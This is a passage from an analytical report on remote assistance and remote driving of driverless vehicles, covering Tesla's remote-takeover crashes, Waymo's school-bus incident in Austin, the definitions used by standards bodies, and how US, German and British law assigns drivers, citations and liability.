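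All five speeds are below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which makes a collision less severe but does not prevent one. The fence and barricade crashes suggest that Tesla's software gave little protection against an operator's mistakes. Either it could not block the commands, or it did not recognize the obstacles in time.

Tesla reported its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, according to Motorhead. In SAE's terms, an engaged ADS performs the entire driving task, so it cannot be engaged while a person is steering. Tesla may have meant only that the system was in use until the operator took over.

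### Why five crashes do not give a crash rate

Tesla files a crash report only after a crash, so the reports leave out any remote takeover in which the operator frees a stuck car without hitting anything. This is why every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, as Lambert points out.

Calculating the crash rate for takeovers requires the number of takeovers as well as the number of crashes. If Tesla's operators had taken over 50 times, five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten ended in a crash, compared with one in a thousand if they had taken over 5,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer. Dividing the crashes by the fleet's total mileage would not solve this, because the result would depend on how often operators take over as well as how well they drive.

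Even a true rate would be hard to compare with ordinary driving, because operators take over cars that are already stuck, sometimes in gaps where a person in the driver's seat might also scrape something. The fairest comparison would be with employees who drive the same stuck cars out by hand.

Motorhead found no case of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the companies' claims that their remote staff do not drive the cars. The finding does not show that advice is safer than remote driving, because the ADS is still driving when a car crashes after bad advice.

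### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a high-speed road without getting fully onto it. A specially trained member of Waymo's Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

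Electrek considers this almost exactly the situation in Houston. Both companies can free a stuck car remotely, but Tesla's car was on a dead-end residential street, and Tesla's direct control is much less restricted than a slow movement at a fixed angle.

McNamara also told the senator that nobody at Waymo can start driving a car remotely. The tool may be an exception, because the agent decides that the car should move and when, although the agent cannot adjust the steering continuously as a remote driver would. If the agent also has to watch for obstacles and stop the car, they are performing part of the driving task. SAE treats a person who parks a car by holding down a key-fob button as a remote driver for the same reason. If the ADS monitors the road and can refuse to move, the prompt is much closer to ordinary advice. McNamara writes that the ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions,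 but does not say whether this applies to the tool.

A late prompt leaves the car standing beside fast traffic slightly longer. It is more dangerous if the agent's view of the road is out of date when the car starts to move. At 2 mph, a car covers about 9 meters in ten seconds, and someone could walk in front of it in that time.

An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles allows a similar maneuver without treating the remote person as a driver (Law Commission, 2023). Once a vehicle has come to an emergency stop, a remote operator may ask its ADS to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph). The ADS must perform the driving task throughout. Waymo's tool is slow enough to fit this description, but it would fit only if the ADS drives while the car moves. Tesla's direct control does not fit, because a person drives the car and can reach 16 km/h.

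### Orders to move or stop

Waymo's car was stopped in a traffic lane after striking a child in Santa Monica, and a remote agent later directed it to the curb. The NTSB, citing SAE's definition, calls this remote assistance but does not describe what the agent sent. If the agent sent a destination or a path, as Waymo's descriptions of its tools suggest, the ADS controlled the speed and steering and could have rejected the instruction.

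The car was stationary, so a delay of a few seconds would have made little difference. But a wrong instruction could have been very dangerous, because after a collision someone may be lying beside or under the car, as happened with Cruise. A mistaken command can therefore do serious harm even when a late one would not.

Motional's agents may also order a car to move or stop. According to Wempe, the ADS still checks the path before it proceeds, so an order to move is similar to an ordinary path suggestion.

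An order to stop is harder to distinguish from driving. When the Law Commission consulted on remote driving, TRL, a British transport research organization, argued that "advising" a car to perform a maneuver looks very much like braking if the maneuver is simply an emergency stop. The agent is making a request if Motional's ADS looks for a safe place and decides how to slow down, but is in effect operating the brakes if the car brakes as soon as the agent presses a button.

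The reason an agent orders a stop also matters. An agent may stop a car to study a confusing fire scene, and a half-second delay then makes little difference. Wempe describes this kind of stop, made "while the situation is assessed." If Motional relied on the agent to stop the car before it reached a firefighter, the same delay could matter a great deal, and the agent would be doing a driver's job. The EU regulation also lets a remote operator ask the ADS to begin an emergency stop without becoming the driver.

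### Kodiak's trucks and Vay's desks

Kodiak develops automated trucks, some of which carry freight with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. In *Vay and Kodiak Partner to Incorporate Assisted Autonomy Technology*, Kodiak (2025) announced that a person can control these trucks remotely in some low-speed situations. That person sits at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals and sees almost all the way around the truck. Vay supplies the desks and the communications software. Kodiak describes the remote drivers as its own, and all hold commercial driver's licenses.

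Kodiak also uses the system to get trucks out of and into customers' sites at the start and end of long-haul trips, and to respond to police officers' hand signals. Companies can handle hand signals through either remote driving or remote assistance. Kodiak's remote driver can steer the truck through, while a remote assistant at another company could tell the ADS what the officer wants.

Whether the truck can refuse a remote driver's command is less certain. EVmagz reports that the remote driver gives directional input while Kodiak's system "retains overall command." Kodiak says it combines human decisions with the automated system's safety controls. This sounds like shared control, but neither source explains which commands the truck would reject. A late command is dangerous whether or not the truck can refuse it, because a driver guiding a truck around a loading yard needs it to respond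 promptly. Kodiak describes the speeds as low but gives no limit.

### The British definition

In 2022, the British standards body BSI defined remote driving much as SAE does. BSI (2023) replaced this with a definition adapted from the Law Commission's. Under the new definition, a person beyond line of sight is driving remotely if they steer, brake, release a brake, accelerate, or monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" in how the vehicle drives.

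The clause on monitoring is the most important change. SAE's definition leads to much the same result, but the British wording makes it explicit and limits it by purpose. The Law Commission says that someone who watches a screen to plan routes or look after passengers is not a driver. It does count a person as driving if they watch for hazards from elsewhere while automation steers the car, and apply an emergency brake if necessary. That person can be a driver before touching any control.

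Waymo says none of its agents watches cars in order to step in. If so, they are clearly outside this clause. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but they would be driving under the British definition only if they were watching in order to intervene immediately.

The British definition is narrower than SAE's in that it covers only people beyond line of sight, so it excludes someone standing beside a car with a key fob.

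BSI's 2023 definition of a remote driver may be broader than its 2022 definition in one respect. The 2022 version included a note that the remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS. The 2023 version has no such note, so a person whose commands the software can block may still be a remote driver, which matters for Kodiak's trucks.

Some developers told the Law Commission that an action as small as releasing the brakes should not make someone a driver. The commission disagreed and pointed to a 1983 case in which a drunk man sat in the driver's seat, released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet. The court found that he had been driving, even though the steering was locked and the key was not in the ignition. On this reasoning, an operator is driving if their nudge directly releases the brake and turns the motor, however short the distance, but not if they ask an ADS to plan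 and carry out the same movement.

Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, raised a more difficult case, in which a remote employee has to report obstacles that the car's sensors miss but has no access to the controls. The commission's first draft counted monitoring as driving only if the person could intervene through the vehicle's controls, so this employee would not have been a driver. The system could hardly be called self-driving either, since it relied on the employee to spot obstacles. The final wording refers to intervention "in the way the vehicle drives," which appears to cover this employee.

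### The three tests applied to each case

| Case | Who sets speed and steering? | Can the vehicle refuse? | Is a late command dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, direct control | The remote operator, up to 10 mph | It can refuse the takeover; not known for later commands | Yes |
| Tesla, nudge | The operator chooses the direction; the rest is not known | Not known | Yes, unless the car checks for obstacles itself |
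| Waymo, 2 mph tool | The tool fixes both; the agent starts the movement | Not known for this tool | Yes, unless the car checks for obstacles itself |
| Waymo, move to the curb in Santa Monica | Apparently the ADS | Yes, by Waymo's account | Hardly, because the car was standing still |
| Motional, order to move | The ADS | Yes | Hardly, because the ADS checks the path |
| Motional, order to stop | The ADS, by Motional's account | Not stated | Only if someone relies on the agent to prevent a collision |
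| Kodiak, low-speed control | The remote driver, perhaps with corrections from the software | Perhaps | Yes |

Tesla's direct control and Kodiak's trucks are cases of remote driving, and the move to the curb in Santa Monica was very probably assistance. Tesla's nudges and Waymo's tool remain uncertain mainly because the companies have not explained what the ADS does while the car moves.

### A continuum or a firm line

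Oxbotica gave the Law Commission the best argument for a continuum between advice and control. Electronics sit between a remote driver's steering wheel and the wheels of the car, and the same is increasingly true for a person in the driver's seat. If a command becomes advice whenever software can alter it, many ordinary drivers are only advising their cars' electronics. Anti-lock brakes change the driver's braking command, and automatic emergency braking can stop a car that its driver is steering into a wall.

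The Academy of Robotics, a British developer, proposed a test based on whether the vehicle can refuse a command. Under this test, a remotely driven vehicle always carries out the commanded path, while an automated driving system treats advice as one option to consider. The test has a serious problem, because a car with automatic emergency braking does not always do what its driver commands, yet that person is still clearly the driver. Control over the vehicle's motion also comes in degrees, from approving a plan to drawing a path to specifying the speed at every point along it.

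The Law Commission accepted that the line between advice and control can be unclear, and called it "a matter of fact and degree" for a court to decide. It still thought the distinction crucial, but recommended that the government regulate remote driving and remote assistance under the same regime so that less would depend on the distinction.

If the automation performs only part of the driving task, and the person who performs the rest does not count as a driver, then nobody is driving. To avoid this, the Law Commission treats a vehicle as self-driving only if its automation performs the whole task, and it treats anyone who performs part of the task as a driver. The British car industry's trade association also wanted a clear distinction between remote driving and automation, because it feared that the public would mistake remotely driven cars for automated ones.

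Both arguments are partly right because they concern different things. The commands people send form a continuum, and no speed or degree of software correction marks the point where advice becomes driving. The duty to react in time is easier to assign. A driver whose car has automatic emergency braking still has to brake for a wall, while a remote assistant who has suggested a path does not have to watch for a child running into it. A company cannot safely leave this duty unassigned, but two people can share it. In 1952, an English court held that a learner and an instructor were both driving the same car.

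The third test is therefore the most useful of the three, since a late command is dangerous mainly when someone away from the vehicle has to react in time. To settle the status of its 2 mph tool under this test, Waymo would have to disclose whether the agent or the ADS must stop the car if somebody steps in front of it.

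## Whether the vehicle can refuse bad advice

Remote assistants will sometimes be wrong, but the companies say their vehicles will not act on the mistakes. Nalevanko writes that a Zoox robotaxi would disregard guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk," even if the tactician had been looking at outdated images. Owens writes that Nuro designed its ADS to override risky inputs. According to Interiano, Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

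Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The ADS always controls the vehicle's motion.
2. The ADS checks advice against what its sensors detect.
3. The ADS rejects unsafe advice.
4. Therefore, a human mistake cannot cause unsafe driving.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey attributes this assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's letter does not contain it. Steakley lists limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection, but none of these would stop a car from following bad advice at low speed.

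### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that the ADS controls the vehicle's motion. May Mobility's agents have no access to the steering or brakes, and TÜV SÜD's audit considered whether Waymo's agents were driving. Tesla's direct control is an exception, and Waymo's 2 mph tool may be another. But an ADS that controls the motion can still follow bad advice, as a driver can when a passenger misreads a road sign.

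Most of the checks that companies describe are for obstacles. Motional's ADS will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, and Waymo's published example of an obstacle is a cyclist. Other advice lifts a restriction, so the vehicle can't use that restriction to check the advice. For instance, after a May Mobility agent approves a choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior, the ADS can still look for people and cars, but the limit on that choice no longer applies.

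An ADS can reject only the advice that it recognizes as unsafe. Interiano nearly concedes this by writing that Aurora's system acts on suggestions "to the full extent of its capability." McNamara writes that Waymo validates its ADS in every software release, but gives no results. The most useful result would be the share of deliberately wrong answers that the ADS blocks in simulation, for each type of question. None of the seven letters includes this figure.

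The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. It would follow only if all unsafe advice looked unsafe to the vehicle's sensors.

### Advice that sensors can and cannot check

An assistant might draw a path through the spot where a pedestrian is standing. The vehicle's sensors detect the pedestrian even if the assistant does not, so the ADS can compare the path with the pedestrian's position and refuse to move.

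Suppose the ADS detects a police officer's raised arm, cannot interpret the gesture, and asks an assistant whether the officer is waving the car through. The assistant wrongly answers yes. The sensors still show the same arm, and the ADS has no interpretation of its own to check the answer against. The same problem arises in SAE's example of the empty bag. If the object is actually a rock, it looks the same to the sensors after the assistant calls it a bag.

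A vehicle can check advice only against evidence that doesn't depend on the person giving it. Sometimes that evidence appears only after the vehicle has started to follow the advice. If a remote agent names the wrong lane at a construction site, the car may detect workers as it enters that lane, and it then has to stop and back out.

Remote assistants probably often give answers that the vehicle cannot check, because vehicles tend to request help with whatever their software finds hard to interpret. McNamara cites the ADS's ability to refuse unsafe guidance as a protection against intruders. This ability should stop an intruder who sends a path into a wall, but it may not stop one who gives false answers about signs and signals.

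### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so oncoming traffic also had to stop.

According to the NTSB, an unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car, now stationary, sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No."

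The Waymo car passed the stopped bus while its stop arms were still extended, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus. There was no crash.

The car responded correctly at first by stopping, and it could have stayed stopped. The assistant's answer apparently led it to proceed. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the ADS lost control of the car's motion or failed to look for pedestrians, yet the car broke a law that protects children getting on and off buses.

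Whether this counts as unsafe driving depends on what the companies mean by "unsafe." In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers earlier incidents of this kind, Waymo acknowledged that driving past a stopped school bus may raise the risk of a collision, but said the car could still detect and avoid people. That ability does offer real protection, but a child can run out from behind a bus too late for any vehicle to brake, which is why the law requires drivers to stop even when they see nobody in the road.

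A slow connection is unlikely to have given the agent outdated information, a possibility the senator's office asks about. The delay at Waymo's American centers is typically a fraction of a second, and the bus still had its stop arms out after the agent replied. It is more plausible that the agent had a poor view of the bus or read the image carelessly, and the vehicles driving past may have made the bus look inactive. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw.

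The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the agent saw another kind of bus, or a school bus with its lights off. Two separate questions would have given the ADS a better chance of detecting a conflict between the agent's answers and its own evidence.

### What investigators have published since

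The NTSB released its preliminary account on March 3 and named no probable cause. Two days later, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported a finding in its headline that the NTSB had not made. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB had not determined why the agent gave it or how the ADS used it.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the investigators later took up another incident, from March 25. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated on April 20, still listed the Austin case as ongoing. An NTSB spokesperson said the final report would take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*. The investigation began in January 2026, which suggests a final report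 in 2027 or early 2028. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, cautions against anticipating the agency's findings on cause and notes that its recommendations are not binding.

NHTSA, which can seek recalls, had been looking at the same behavior since October 2025. Nearly six weeks before the January incident, it asked Waymo how either the ADS or a remote assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus, and demanded video of any remote assistance in such incidents (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

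In its recall report, filed a week after that request, Waymo said a car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo traced the behavior to a change in how its software predicted the movements of other road users. The cause it gave did not involve a human's answer to the car. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and had finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025.

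Incidents continued after the update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, and that the agency will now look for their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the agency's filing, adds that the total count is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

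### What one case can show

If the NTSB confirms that the car moved because of the agent's answer, the Austin case alone will refute the companies' broad conclusion, at least for illegal and risky driving. It does not undermine the narrower claim that an ADS can reject a path through a pedestrian, since nobody in Austin proposed such a path.

The case does not show how often agents give wrong answers. Calculating that rate would require the number of school bus questions agents had answered, and Waymo treats its remote assistance figures as confidential. The case also does not show that the cars would do better alone. Agents may have correctly kept many cars waiting, and those cases would not have led to citations. The earlier incidents in Waymo's recall report also show that its software could pass a school bus illegally without any human error.

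Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Remote agents may not have caused all of these, but the January incident was not necessarily the only one in which an agent gave a wrong answer.

### Guarding against a wrong answer

A company could let its vehicles ask for help only when they can safely wait for it. Motional and Aurora describe versions of this rule in their letters. It protects against a late answer or a lost connection, but it would not have helped in Austin, where the car was already waiting and proceeded because it received the wrong answer.

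A stricter rule would let an assistant make the vehicle more cautious but never less. Under this rule, the Waymo car would have remained stopped until its own sensors detected the stop arms folding away. Applying the rule in every situation would defeat much of the purpose of remote assistance, because many requests come from vehicles that need a person's permission to move. It makes more sense for a short list of situations, such as school buses and railroad crossings, where moving too soon could be catastrophic.

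Another safeguard is to require a second answer when the stakes are high. Its value depends partly on how likely the ADS thought the danger was before it asked. Suppose agents answer the school bus question correctly 98% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. If the ADS first puts the chance of active signals at *p*, the chance after one "No" is

*q* = 0.02*p* / (0.02*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*))

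For two independent answers of "No," the formula uses 0.02² and 0.98² instead. The 98% figure is invented because no company publishes its agents' error rates.

| Chance of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After two independent answers of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |

Whether the car should then go depends on *H*, the harm expected from passing an active bus, and *W*, the harm from waiting behind an inactive one. It should go only if *qH* is less than (1 − *q*)*W*. If *H* is a thousand times *W*, *q* has to be below about 0.1%. In the table, one "No" never brings *q* that low, and two do so only if the ADS began with a 50% probability that the bus was active.

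But two agents looking through the same blocked camera do not make independent errors. If the second agent repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the 0.4% in the table rises to more than 8%. A second answer would help more if the second agent saw a different camera view or did not know the first one's answer. Getting a second answer would also double the work on those questions, which could matter during a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

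None of the seven letters describes a requirement for a second answer. McNamara writes that a Waymo agent who makes a mistake instantly loses certification until retrained. This may reduce errors, but it does not catch a wrong answer before the car moves.

A company could also let the vehicle's own evidence outweigh the human answer. The companies say they already do this for paths, where a detected object overrides a suggestion. McNamara extends this to information, writing that the ADS decides whether to use or reject any "piece of data or advice" from an agent, but he does not explain what would lead it to reject a plain "No." In the table, an ADS that started at 90% should not have moved after one such answer.

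This safeguard relies on the same judgment that was in doubt when the ADS sent its question. Waymo's recall is a reason to limit trust in that judgment, at least around school buses. A better approach would be to give the ADS another source of evidence. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. An ADS could also use that data to recognize that the bus ahead is on its morning route, which would make a "No" much less believable. Koopman also notes that Waymo rejected a simpler precaution, the Austin school district's request that it stop operating during active school bus hours.

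### When a vehicle overrules its remote driver

A human mistake is more directly dangerous in remote driving because the person's commands move the car. Under SAE's definition, the remote driver has authority to overrule the ADS, but a vehicle that could block some commands might have avoided the fence and the barricade that Tesla's operators hit.

Tesla's published safeguards mostly govern when an operator may take control and how fast the car may go. Steakley adds that the system may restrict some functions, depending on the vehicle's situation, but does not mention checking whether a command would drive the car into something.

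Overruling a remote driver is most justified when a collision is imminent, because the driver sees the road with a delay. Even then, the software has to weigh the risk of stopping needlessly. If *p* is the chance that the obstacle is real, *C* the harm of hitting it and *S* the harm of a needless stop, the car should brake when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*. If a collision would be 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds about 2%. On a railroad crossing, a needless stop could be as bad as the collision, and the threshold would then be 50%. Software that uses the same threshold everywhere will either fail to brake for too many real obstacles or sometimes stop the car in a dangerous place.

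Overruling the remote driver is also risky because they often take over after the ADS has failed. For example, an ADS might mistake steam for a solid object and stop. A remote driver sees that it is steam and tries to drive through, but if the same perception software can block the command, the car stays stuck. If shared control can also change the steering, a false detection could send the car toward a real obstacle.

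A veto also does not protect against hazards that the sensors miss. The tree stump that Tesla's car hit in Houston was hidden in grass, so software that checked the operator's commands against detected obstacles might well have allowed those commands.

One compromise is to let the vehicle brake for a suspected obstacle but allow the remote driver to cancel the stop with a separate command and proceed at no more than walking pace. The driver could then get past steam that the vehicle mistook for an obstacle, or move the vehicle off a railroad crossing. But a driver who misjudges the picture on the screen could also cancel a necessary stop.

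## Who is legally responsible

After a crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, courts and officials may have to decide separately who was driving, who receives the traffic citation, who pays for the harm, and whether everyone involved held the right license or permit. In an ordinary crash, most of these responsibilities fall on the person behind the wheel, but when remote staff are involved, they can fall on different people. In California, for instance, a robotaxi company can receive the citation for a maneuver that its remote assistant approved. The assistant must hold a driver's license but is not legally the driver.

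### Who counts as the driver

California has the newest rules, approved on April 28, 2026, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a driver as the person who drives or physically controls an autonomous vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned its definitions of remote driver and remote assistant with SAE's after the industry objected to its first draft.

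California allows remote assistants to alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, which SAE's definition does not mention. They must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. Being able to order a stop therefore does not make someone a driver in California, although watching the road to decide when to order one probably does.

Under the rules, a vehicle is in "autonomous mode" when its ADS performs the driving task and in "conventional mode" when a person in the driver's seat controls it. A remotely driven car is in neither mode. The remote driver still seems to fit the general definition of a driver, which does not mention the seat, but the mismatch could lead to legal disputes. The rules also cover only vehicles with a Level 3, 4 or 5 ADS, so they provide no permit for a service like Vay's, whose cars have no such system.

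Nevada Administrative Code's *Autonomous Vehicles* instead defines the operator of a robotaxi as the person who causes the vehicle to engage its autonomous mode, whether or not that person is inside. A remote assistant who answers a question partway through a trip has not engaged that mode, and so is apparently not the operator. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicles* adds that no traffic law requires a human driver while a Level 4 or 5 ADS operates the vehicle. It treats the ADS as performing the physical acts that the law would otherwise require of a driver.

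Germany has separate laws for remote driving and automated vehicles. Under its remote driving ordinance, a remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they are steering or are supposed to be steering. Someone who walks away from the desk mid-trip is therefore still the driver. Automated vehicles are covered by a law that took effect in July 2021 and an ordinance that completed it a year later, according to BMDV's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), a draft of the remote driving ordinance.

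Germany's 2021 law created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving from outside the vehicle and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously and is not the driver. The law also requires the vehicle to check any maneuver the supervisor specifies, and to stop safely instead if the maneuver would endanger people. American companies describe this kind of veto as a feature of their own designs.

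British law is still changing. The Law Commission found in its 2023 advice on remote driving that no law expressly requires a driver to be inside the vehicle, which leaves the legality of remote driving unclear. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the matter by specifying that a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle would therefore not qualify if a remote employee were watching in order to brake.

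Parliament passed the act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to open a permit scheme for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027. The Law Commission's recommended licensing system for remote driving companies is not in the act and remains a proposal.

### The law behind Vay's service in Nevada

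Vay's cars have no automated driving system, so Nevada's law on autonomous vehicles doesn't apply to them. The most likely legal basis for the service is *Alternative Electronic Transportation Systems*, a chapter that the legislature added to the Nevada Revised Statutes in 2019 and that excludes such systems.

The chapter's definition does not clearly cover remote driving. One part covers equipment that lets "a person in a vehicle" steer and brake without touching the controls, and another covers vehicles that operate without a person's active control or monitoring. A remote driver is outside the vehicle but actively controls it. The chapter mentions remote control only for "mobile transportation devices," which carry property and are not vehicles.

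The state's Department of Motor Vehicles addressed this by regulation. Section 482B.Sec. 7 of the Nevada Administrative Code, in effect since August 1, 2023, makes whoever controls such a vehicle its operator, even if that person is in "a remote location that is outside of the vehicle." This describes Vay's remote drivers. If someone challenged the regulation, a court might have to decide whether the department had the authority to extend the statute that far.

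The timing also fits, since Vay began driving empty cars in Las Vegas later in 2023. That September, Caleb Varner, then Vay's general manager, said in the City of Las Vegas' *Teledriving Company Moves To Las Vegas* (2023) that starting there would have been very difficult without help from state and city agencies. He named no statute or permit, so the connection between Vay and this chapter is an inference.

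Nevada Administrative Code's *§ 482B.Sec. 11* requires a vehicle that someone may control remotely to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. Nevada DMV's *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the draft that preceded the adopted rules, defined that condition as a "reasonably safe state," which may include a complete stop. The draft didn't specify where the vehicle must stop.

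The draft was also narrower than the statute it was meant to carry out. The statute calls for regulations that require anyone who operates or tests these vehicles to have $5 million in insurance or other security and to report all crashes. The draft applied both requirements only to testing. If the department kept those limits in the final text, a company with paying customers may have to report less to the state than one that is still testing.

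### Licenses, permits and driving records

The California DMV holds remote drivers to much the same requirements as test drivers who sit in the car, but its requirements for remote assistants are less demanding.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Driver's license | Valid for the vehicle type and held for at least three years | Valid |
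| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years | No requirement |
| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Company must describe how it prevents fatigue | Yes | No |
| Limits on working hours for heavy trucks | Yes | No |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these duties to companies that have moved beyond testing.

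The rules don't specify which jurisdiction must issue an assistant's license, but they require the company to record which one did. A Philippine license may therefore be enough for Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. For remote driving, Germany requires both the driver and the equipment to be in the country. The Law Commission recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements let Britain enforce its rules there. Neither applies to assistants who only give advice.

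Federal limits on truck drivers' hours apply to a remote driver who moves a heavy truck around a yard entrance, but not to an assistant who advises the same truck on a freeway. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and California's new rules would not shorten them. Fatigue can cause an assistant to give a wrong answer, so the fact that the ADS drives does not justify exempting assistants from limits on hours.

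Germany's 2022 ordinance, as first issued, required technical supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification. For remote drivers, the emphasis is instead on training with the vehicle. DVR's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Verkehrssicherheitsrates* (2024), the German Road Safety Council's comments on an early draft, quotes a clause that made the vehicle's keeper responsible for this training.

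Nevada leaves more to the companies. Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state officials, explains that the department neither tests nor certifies autonomous vehicles and issues no permits by level of automation. Manufacturers certify themselves. The 2022 draft would have required an affidavit that every operator of a remotely driven fleet had been trained in the system. The affidavit for a single vehicle would also have had to confirm that the operator held a driver's license, but the one for fleets would not.

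Companies that carry passengers in autonomous vehicles also need a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which has approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority approves autonomous vehicle network applications for Tesla, Waymo and Aviari*). Vay's rental service does not appear to need this permit, because its customers drive the cars themselves.

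California's application process may also give the department some of the information that the companies withheld from Senator Markey. A company that wants to run driverless cars must describe what triggers a remote assistance request, how quickly staff respond, the average and maximum latency, and how it decides how many assistants to have on duty. The public might not see these answers, because the state's public records law exempts trade secrets.

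### Who receives the citation

Police in California used to have nobody to cite when a driverless car broke a traffic law. They can now cite the company for moving violations, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the change implements Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law.

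An officer issues a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer for an alleged violation that took place in autonomous mode. In these rules, "manufacturer" includes a company that adds automation to another firm's car. The notice probably gets most of its force from the department's power to restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating area when public safety requires it.

If a remote assistant's wrong answer led a robotaxi in California to pass a school bus, as happened in Austin, the company would receive the notice rather than the assistant, because the ADS was performing the driving task throughout.

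The notice does not apply when a remote driver runs a red light, because the car is not in autonomous mode. An officer would have to cite the remote driver under ordinary traffic law, and would first need the company's records to identify them. It is similarly unclear who was driving the Vay car that a Las Vegas taxi driver accused of running a red light. Under Nevada's regulation, the remote driver would be the operator if one was in control, but if a customer was at the wheel, the customer would be responsible for any violation.

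German law avoids much of this difficulty because it treats the remote driver as the driver for traffic offenses too. In Britain, the 2024 act will make the company behind an authorized automated vehicle answerable to a regulator for how the vehicle drives. A company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board will also need an operator's license, which will make it responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The act will not treat individual assistants as the driver.

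### Federal crash reports and Senator Markey's bill

The federal government does not license remote assistants. Its main rule on remote operations is a standing order from NHTSA, last revised in June 2025, that requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system. The driver field on the reporting form includes an option for a remote operator. Tesla selected that option for three of the five crashes that happened under remote control.

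An entry in this field states who the company says was driving and does not determine who was at fault. It could still help an injured person, because a company that reported a remote driver would find it awkward to argue in court that the driver had only given advice.

The order counts an ADS as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This may explain why Tesla reported "verified engaged" for crashes in which a person was steering, since the operator could have taken over within those 30 seconds. The engagement field therefore doesn't show whether the ADS or a person was in control at impact.

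The federal order covers crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. It does not cover crashes of remotely driven cars that have neither, even when people are injured. California's revised rules rely on copies of the federal reports instead of defining a reportable crash separately, so crashes outside the federal order can also be missing from the state's collision data.

In March 2026, Senator Markey promised a bill on remote staff, but it had not become law by early December. For now, the matters it was meant to cover depend on the states.

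### One collision with three possible causes

Suppose an empty car is waiting behind a delivery truck that blocks its lane. It pulls into the oncoming lane and collides with a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. Who pays for the injury depends on why the car pulled into that lane.

In the United States, state law on negligence and defective products would largely decide who is liable. Insurance and bond rules only ensure that money is available to pay damages. For example, a company testing driverless cars in California must be able to pay at least $5 million in damages, but an injured cyclist would still have to show that someone is liable. The principles of negligence and product liability are settled, but courts have rarely applied them to remote staff, so it is unclear how they would apply.

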